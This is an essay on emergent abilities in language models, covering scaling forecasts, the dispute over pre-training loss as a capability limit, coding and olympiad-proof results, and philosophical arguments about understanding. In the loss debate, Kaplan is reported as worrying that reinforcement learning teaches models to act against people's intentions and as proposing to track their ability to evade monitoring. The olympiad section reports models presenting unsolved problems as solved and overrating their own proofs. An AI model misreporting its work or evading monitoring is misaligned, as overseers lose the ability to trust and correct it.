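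They illustrate misunderstanding with a sentence in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. People know immediately that "they" means the councillors. A model that gives each group a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence, and it could avoid all of that loss by understanding the sentence.

The theory assumes that each passage of text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random, and that simple multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the passage. It also assumes that the loss on these questions closely tracks the avoidable loss on ordinary text. Arora and Goyal prove that, because each passage mixes skills at random, a small set of failed passages can't contain a large share of the passages for very many skills. Under these assumptions, a model with a low overall error rate must therefore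 be competent at most skills.

The argument for single skills extends to combinations of skills. Suppose that a model fails on 10% of passages, and that a model with ten times the parameters and training text fails on 5%. If passages are joined in twos, and a double passage counts as failed when the model fails on either half, the larger model fails on at most 10% of the doubles. It therefore does at least as well on double passages as the smaller model did on single ones. If each passage needs eight skills, each double needs sixteen, which can be grouped into eight random pairs. The guarantee for single skills in the smaller model therefore applies to pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase in parameters and text extends it to groups of four, and one more to groups of eight.

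Arora and Goyal's theory describes gradual change, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". Their guarantee applies only once the loss is low enough, somewhat like the threshold Du's team measured, but competence then grows steadily. The theory also makes an unusual prediction that, at equal loss, models should learn skills better from text that combines more of them per passage. Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had separated texts this way. Their own evidence from language models is an illustration in which a chatbot wrote a few lines combining pronouns, logic, physics and sentiment. They report that chatbots do worse when the skills to be combined include rarer ones.

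### Combinations that the training text never contained

Arora and Goyal use a counting argument against the strictest form of the charge that language models merely copy, which is that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text. If there are 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 10²⁷ possible groups of eight, and a training set of 10¹³ tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A model that is competent at even a tenth of the groups must therefore be handling combinations that were not in its training text.

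The count is sound, but the competence is inferred from the theory, not measured. That inference assumes that text mixes skills at random and that "skill" is defined clearly enough for skills to be counted. The experiments on artificial data provide more direct evidence. Okawa's generator drew small blue triangles although its training data contained none. Lubana's team estimate that their model could have scored at most 20% on matching descriptions to entities by using memorised pairs, and it scored 30 to 35%.

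So training a network to reproduce examples can teach it more than the examples themselves, at least in small networks. This is evidence against literal copying, but a sceptic can accept it and still hold that models only recombine familiar parts without understanding why the parts fit together. Arora and Goyal also guarantee competence only on text like the training text, and even there a model may misapply some skills or never learn them.

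## Attempts to forecast abilities from smaller models

If new abilities emerge unpredictably, it should be impossible to predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller models. Researchers have tried to make such predictions since at least 2023, with mixed results, though a method from November 2026 does much better than earlier ones.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a prediction of how well it would write code. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 explains the method. The developers measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass every check, in models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They then assumed a power law in training compute, C:

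average of −ln(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

Suppose a small model passes 1% of the time, so −ln(pass rate) is 4.6, and each tenfold increase in compute halves this number. The pass rates would then be 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. The scores climb steeply, but anyone who knew the formula could have predicted them. Schaeffer's group later used a similar formula to explain jumps that had already happened.

The developers sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. They left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solved them too rarely to estimate a pass rate. Those are the problems on which an ability that small models lack might have appeared, so the forecast provides little evidence about whether such abilities can be predicted.

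The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How often there is a trend to extend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing results on 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores followed a simple, predictable trend as pre-training loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped or showed no clear pattern. Minor changes, such as measuring the loss on different text, could alter the result.

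Forecasting may be difficult partly because average loss hides differences in how well models predict individual tokens. For example, on a test text of two tokens, one model might give each correct token a probability of 0.5, while another gives them 0.25 and 1. Both have an average loss of 0.69, but only the second has mastered one of the tokens.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including Lourie, trained a small network to forecast a language model's task scores from the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens. Given those probabilities and the scores from the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted scores for the rest of the run on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the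 true future losses. A version of the network given only average probabilities did worse on eight of ten standard benchmarks than a version given no probabilities.

This helps a developer whose training run is already under way, but not one who is deciding whether to pay for a larger model and whose small models all score zero.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues used small models to estimate the size at which larger ones would begin to succeed at a task. They finetuned the small models on examples of the task, which makes scores start rising at a smaller model size. More examples lower that size further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in a prompt, to estimate when models without the finetuning would begin to succeed. They checked the method on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, for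 which the answer was already known. In some cases it worked for models with up to four times as much compute as those in the fit, which is a small range compared with the gaps in the early graphs.

### Hints for models that score zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, also make the task easier for small models, but without retraining them. They give each model part of a correct solution and vary the amount, which they call the hint level, H. At H = 0 the test is the original one. They tried three kinds of hint:

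- In truncation, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution. H is the fraction shown, and the researchers reword the solution so that it never states the final answer.
- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out.
- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps to choose each token, and a higher H gives the teacher more influence.

Logit mixing adds the two models' raw scores for each possible token before converting them to probabilities. At H = 1, this is equivalent to multiplying the models' probabilities and rescaling. If a weak model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the right token has a 69% chance after rescaling.

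The main experiments used Delphi, an open family of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Its developers trained them with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Delphi models trained with fewer than about 10²² operations score close to zero on the word problems of GSM8K. When half the words of the solution are visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scores above 7%. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer, and larger models generally continue to score higher than smaller ones.

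The researchers then fit a single formula to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and B are the top and bottom of the curve, and F is a floor below which accuracy can't fall. The six numbers to fit are A, B, F and the three b's.

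An invented example shows why this helps. Let A = 1, B = 0, F = 2%, b₁ = 2, b₂ = 10 and b₃ = −47. The scores are then:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.2 | H = 0.4 | H = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 10²² | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Without hints, the two smallest models both score 2%, so there is no trend to extrapolate. With hints, the smallest scores 27% at H = 0.6, and the next scores 27% at H = 0.4. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the hint needed for that score by 0.2. If this pattern holds, a model trained with 10²² operations should score 27% at H = 0.2, and one trained with 10²³ should score 27% without a hint. Researchers can make this forecast without training either of the larger models.

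### How good the hinted forecasts are

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict this score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the same models' unhinted scores, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced this error to 12 points.

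Similar tests covered the Qwen and Gemma families, which their developers had already post-trained. These tests used AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions. Across all the tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The standard method can be very inaccurate when it has only a few near-zero scores. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100%. The true score was 12%, and the average of the truncation and masking forecasts was off by 3 points.

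This is strong evidence that at least some rises from near zero are foreseeable. It comes close to the smooth measure Wei had asked for, one that can forecast a harsh score. But the error figures may not be a good guide to future models, because the large models already existed and the researchers chose their formula after seeing how whole families behaved. OpenAI, by contrast, committed to its forecast before GPT-4 was finished. Delphi was also the only family designed for this kind of study, with the same recipe used at every size.

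Averaging over random seeds also made the forecasts much more accurate. The researchers had three training runs for most sizes of Delphi model. When they averaged these runs, the logit-mixing forecasts missed by 3.3 points on average across nine choices of which small models to include. With a single run per size, the average error was 10.2 points. In the experiments on repeated training runs, too, one run per size could give a very misleading curve.

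The forecasts also depend on the type of hint. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, masking alone predicted much too low a score for Delphi, and truncation alone much too high a score. Small models made little use of written solutions, and none below 10²² operations scored above 12% even when truncation showed it every step. Logit mixing avoids this problem but requires a better model, the teacher, that splits text into the same tokens. The teacher for Delphi was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt. For the Qwen and Gemma families, the researchers used the largest model in each fit as the teacher, and the forecasts were poor.

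The formula also keeps a flat stretch before the rise. For Delphi, the fitted floor was 2.5%, slightly above what models below 10²² operations scored without hints. The ability is therefore still emergent in Wei's sense, but the forecast makes its appearance unsurprising. The sharp corner where the curve leaves the floor comes from the formula and doesn't show an abrupt change inside the models. Hinted scores improve well before unhinted ones, which suggests gradual progress below the floor. Finishing someone else's solution is easier than finding one, but the forecasts would be hard to explain if the two were unrelated.

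van Adrichem and colleagues also compared hints with loss. They took seven weak models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems and ranked them by their loss on the worked solutions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 means chance, this scored 0.33. On Humanity's Last Exam, with another seven weak models, it scored −0.05. A single hinted attempt at each problem gave a better ranking on both tests. A continuous measure is therefore not enough by itself, since it also has to track the ability in question.

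### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

The same issue lies behind the debate over Pachocki's proposal to compare developers by their pre-training loss. His argument is that post-training and other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a summary for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss on OpenAI's code:

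| Loss | Ability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (a projection) | New abilities, not yet known |

A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% on the correct next token, and 0.76 to one of 47%. A change from reasoning step by step to solving open problems can't be inferred from that increase of seven percentage points. Pachocki accepts that loss doesn't correspond directly to real tasks, and adds that nobody knows how far it can fall. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but would remove only a seventh of it if the floor were 0.2.

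The loss itself is hard to forecast by date. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured from February 2026 onwards, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in less than six months. At the slower rate before that, it would take more than three years. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration was a one-off, which occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then two years of accumulated research paid off at once. If so, extrapolating from the faster rate would be a mistake. The user presents this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

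The main objection to using loss is that it doesn't capture post-training. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but reinforcement learning comes later and that loss doesn't reflect it. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports his examples, which use Anthropic's overall capability score. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

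Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also warns that the comparison may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress isn't reflected in loss. He compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, and found that their scores on a broad index of tests still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text. He isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

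Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit. A developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse without making the model less capable. A cap would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. He would track a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

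Even if Pachocki is right about post-training, somebody who knew GPT-4o's loss in 2024 could not have predicted o1's score from it. This doesn't conflict with the finding by Du's team that models with equal loss get equal scores, because their models had no post-training. Loss is a useful guide to ability among models trained in much the same way, but a poor one when the training methods change.

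### Which abilities will exist

All the successful forecasts predict a score on an existing test. OpenAI chose HumanEval, and hinted scaling laws start from a set of problems with worked solutions. None of the methods above predicts which new abilities a larger model will have. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's projection for 0.68 to 0.70 is that new abilities will come, but it doesn't specify which ones, and people don't yet have tests for them.

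It may be possible to forecast a dangerous ability that people can already describe. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task. For example, a small model might start a simulated cyberattack with the first few steps already done. They haven't tried this. They estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a method that needs fewer attempts would be valuable.

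Hints are harder to produce at the limits of human knowledge. No worked solutions existed to show to smaller models for the open mathematical problems that models began to solve at a loss of about 0.76. A forecaster could have used solved problems of similar difficulty instead, but would have had to guess which ones were similar.

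## How code writing and proof solving arrived

Writing programs and proving theorems are the usual examples of abilities that only large models have. In 2021, OpenAI published coding scores for models spanning a thousandfold range of sizes, so anyone can look for a threshold. Looking for one in theorem proving is harder because most of the progress came after 2024, when the leading American developers no longer published their models' sizes.

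### Python functions in 2021

GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on a further 100 billion tokens of public Python code. They called the result Codex, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

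They also wrote HumanEval, the test that OpenAI later used for its GPT-4 forecast. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description in English, and comes with about eight checks. In 90% of attempts, the largest Codex could write a function that adds 1 to each number in a list. It succeeded in 17% of attempts at adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and in 0.5% at undoing a scheme that rotates letters in groups of three. The overall percentages of problems solved were:

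| Codex parameters | One attempt | Any of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| 25 million | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| 42 million | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| 85 million | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| 679 million | 16.2 | 41.0 |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4 | 59.5 |
| 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |

Codex's scores rise with each increase in model size, without a jump. GPT models without the extra training on code scored close to 0% even at 12 billion parameters, while Codex could write a little code at 12 million. Changing the training text lowered the apparent threshold about a thousandfold.

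Other models fall in between. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was trained on text that was about 8% code. It scored 11.6%, slightly less than a Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters. Chen and colleagues also expected general pre-training to help, since the problems are in English, but models that started from GPT-3's family learned faster than models that started from scratch and ended up no better at code. The team suggested this was because the code collection was so large.

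The kind of code also mattered. Much of GitHub consists of configuration files and scripts, so the team trained Codex further on self-contained functions from programming contests and from projects with automatic tests. This raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 37.7%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a score of 33.5% for Meta's later Code LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, and 23.7% for its general-purpose LLaMA, with 65 billion.

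Codex was much worse at combining steps than at coding each one alone. Chen and colleagues wrote descriptions that chained together simple operations such as converting text to lowercase and removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can normally chain ten.

### Many attempts, and programs that run their own tests

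The last column of the table is a measure called pass@100. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, researchers let a model make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are right. Of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 49%, and it underestimates pass@3 on average.

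A high pass@100 is only useful to somebody who can tell which of the 100 programs works. The Codex model trained on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. Choosing the attempt with the highest average probability per token raised this to 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%.

Coding agents do this selection themselves. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and revises, so each attempt can use information from the previous one. Chen and colleagues had treated repeated sampling as an approximation of this process. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), many developers date the start of such agents to the company's Sonnet models 3.5 to 3.7, released in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 can use browsers and terminals on its own at a level that required larger, more expensive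 models a few months earlier.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard and solved a problem that no university team solved (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). By then, a system's score depended on how long it could work and what it could check, as well as on the size of its network.

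### Olympiad proofs, March to July 2025

In early 2025 the best models rivalled top human contestants on AIME, which requires only numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs, using the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Testing began within hours of the problems' release and eventually covered 11 models, each with four attempts per problem. Former olympiad contestants marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

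Seven of the models averaged 2 points or less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and a May version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 12.6. Nearly all the points came from the two easiest problems. Models skipped essential steps as trivial, or checked a few small cases and generalized from them without proof. Their answers almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved one.

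Some mistakes seem to come from reinforcement learning that rewards only a final answer. On a problem that required finding all the positive integers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number had it, then gave "2" as its answer. Models also graded proofs poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human markers gave them 0.9.

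In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving the first five problems but not the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). That score was high enough for a gold medal, which only about 8% of human contestants win. Google's systems had scored 28 the year before, but according to Notebookcheck, they needed the problems translated into a formal language and took days to solve some of them. The 2025 Gemini wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

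In 2026 the Chinese company RedNote submitted its AI model's solutions to the maths Olympiad's organisers and received full marks, a first for AI according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026).

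### What changed in four months

The March and July results come from different exams and different systems, so the gap between 10 points and 35 exaggerates how much the models improved. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, provide a better comparison because they gave the July problems to publicly available models. Even when they chose the best of 32 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31.6% of the marks, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. When they prompted the models to repeatedly check their solutions for errors and revise them, each solved five of the six problems.

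The procedure changed neither the models' parameters nor their training, so extra work at answer time was enough to raise them from failing most of the exam to a gold-medal score. GPT-5 came out after the problems were public, so its training data might have included them, but the other two models came out before. The 32 independent attempts didn't reach that score, which suggests that checking matters more than the number of attempts. In a related approach, Google's July system explored several lines of solution in parallel, according to Maginative, but Google hasn't published enough to show how much this contributed.

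Reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. Its effect is harder to isolate because it also teaches models to write longer chains of thought. DeepSeek built the January and May versions of R1 on the same base model, with 671 billion parameters, but used more computing power to post-train the May version. In Petrov's test, the January version scored 2.0 and the May version scored 12.6. However, the May version came out two months after the problems did, so its training data may have included them.

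Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 avoid that problem by averaging many tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same pre-training loss, 0.279, while their overall capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Better next-token prediction therefore didn't produce the gain. The largest increase came with Sonnet 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering, so here too the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are mixed together.

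For o3, OpenAI used ten times as much computing as for its predecessor in both reinforcement learning and reasoning, and found that performance kept improving. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell which change was responsible.

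Nobody outside the companies knows whether the July systems had more parameters than the models that failed in March. The experiments with public models show only that they didn't need more.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. They base this on pass@k results. To illustrate the pattern they found with invented numbers, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after reinforcement learning it solves A in 90% and B never.

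| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better than its base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but worse when each gets 100. Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using base models from the Qwen and LLaMA families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

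A model given hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck. To check for this, the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest word problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Code is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck, and the curves crossed in programming too. The team also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, though on only two problems, and found them typical of what the base model would write itself.

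Distillation, another kind of post-training, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. It trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the number of parameters doesn't set the limit that Yue's team found.

Researchers disagree about whether the limit applies to larger amounts of reinforcement learning. The mathematics models in the main comparison were trained on two collections of problems, while 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia report in *ProRL* (2025) that more training can do this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic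 puzzles, and it learned to solve some that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the conclusion of Yue's team, for training that orders problems by difficulty. Order might matter because reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one during training. With the eight attempts per problem typical of Yue's experiments, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost never get a reward. Practice on easier problems might first raise that success rate enough for training to work.

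The two sides may also differ about what counts as having an ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the figure to 99% per step, the trained model will succeed 37% of the time. In one sense the base model could already write the proof, but checking that many attempts to find it would be impractical. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts, and they limit their claim to numbers that are practical to run. Their evidence that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability is good for short problems, but the distinction between improving reliability and adding an ability matters much less for long proofs and programs, where small gains per step multiply.

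### How far the thresholds have fallen

Understanding AI notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Wei's team listed that size as a threshold. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA scored 46.9% with 13 billion parameters. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, over three times as many as GPT-3, but by the usual approximation the training took only a quarter of the compute. The scaling law Hoffmann's team refitted in 2022 gives the two models almost the same loss, 2.02 for LLaMA and 2.00 for GPT-3, so the extra text is enough to explain why the smaller model caught up.

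Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University named the general trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. Among open models, the highest density doubled about every three months, which would cut the size needed for a given score more than tenfold in a year. However, the scores come from well-known benchmarks, and developers can raise such scores by training on similar questions.

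The blogger tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that the closed models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.6 matched or beat GPT-4 in 2024 at between a quarter and an eighth of its size. The developers haven't confirmed those sizes.

The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 took more than twice as much compute to train as the larger GPT-3, because Meta trained it on so much text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured progress against compute rather than model size. Using thousands of open models, they estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute, then checked whether later models exceeded that ceiling. The ceiling hardly moved between 2024 and early 2025 on four of six tests, including one of expert knowledge and one of graduate-level science, but it kept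 rising on the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark.

They also compared models before and after post-training. Pre-trained models were already close to the ceiling on the knowledge test but far below it in mathematics. This fits the olympiad results, in which much of the improvement came after pre-training. Falling size thresholds therefore have at least two causes. For knowledge, developers have mainly replaced parameters with more training text, while in mathematics they have also found better ways to use a given amount of compute.

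According to 机器之心, Kaplan makes a stronger claim about Anthropic's own models in his December 2026 article. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

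This is still about 300 times GPT-3's training compute. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The figure covers one training run per model, including its post-training, but not the experiments that led to it. Kaplan says compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run those experiments and produce training data.

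If Kaplan is right, some of the most capable models fall below the 10²⁶ operations that laws in California and New York use to define a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking for a limit of 10²⁵ since June 2026. A lower limit would also go out of date, though perhaps not as fast as Anthropic's progress suggests. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many training improvements help large runs much more than small ones.

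### What a size threshold can still mean

As with PaLM on Word in Context, a success at some size is much stronger evidence of how large a model must be than a failure is. Codex showed that 12 million parameters are enough for the easiest HumanEval problems. The 12-billion-parameter GPT's failure showed only that this size was too small for a model trained on that text and tested in that way. A published threshold is therefore an upper limit on the size an ability requires, and better training data, post-training or checking can lower it.

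There must also be a lower limit, since a network with few parameters can store only so many facts. Zhao's team found something like this limit for counting, which single-layer networks never extended to longer sequences. Nobody has found such a limit for code or proofs. That would require showing that small models fail with every kind of training and any practical amount of reasoning, and each new method adds another case to test. Developers can still use a threshold for planning if they keep their data, training and testing the same across model sizes.

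## What "understanding" could mean

Codex wrote working Python functions, but we can't tell from any pass rate whether it understood them, because people mean different things by "understand". Some definitions require only that a model do well enough on hard enough problems, while others might exclude even a model that never made a mistake.

### A man following rules in Chinese

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions eating.

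Searle imagines himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and some questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that no program is enough for understanding by itself, because programs work with the form of symbols (syntax) and not their meaning (semantics).

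For GPT-3, the rulebook would be 175 billion numbers with instructions to multiply and add them. At two operations per number, a man who did one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce one token. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but it does rely on our intuition about whether such a process could understand, and we have little intuition about a process that takes 11,000 years of arithmetic per token.

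The best-known objection is the systems reply, which is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and notes does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

That last step is weak. A computer can run an emulator of an old games console, and the emulated console can crash while the computer keeps running. What is true of a program isn't always true of the thing running it, so the man's failure to understand Chinese may not show that the system he is running fails to understand it. Searle considers a version of this reply in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He objects that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle comes after which. The only reason to credit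 it with more is that its answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands, but his example doesn't prove that it lacks understanding.

Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of them from a camera. Many current models are trained on images as well as text, but if Searle is right, this makes no difference to whether they understand.

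Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He holds that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain's biology, and that whether other materials have the same powers is an empirical question, but he gives no test for them. His argument also has no implications for performance, because he assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. Language models could therefore solve any number of problems without refuting it, and anyone who expects them to fail on new problems needs a different argument.

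### The machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks whether the capacity to respond sensibly to anything a person might type is enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. It does the same after each reply, matching the whole conversation so far. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long test.

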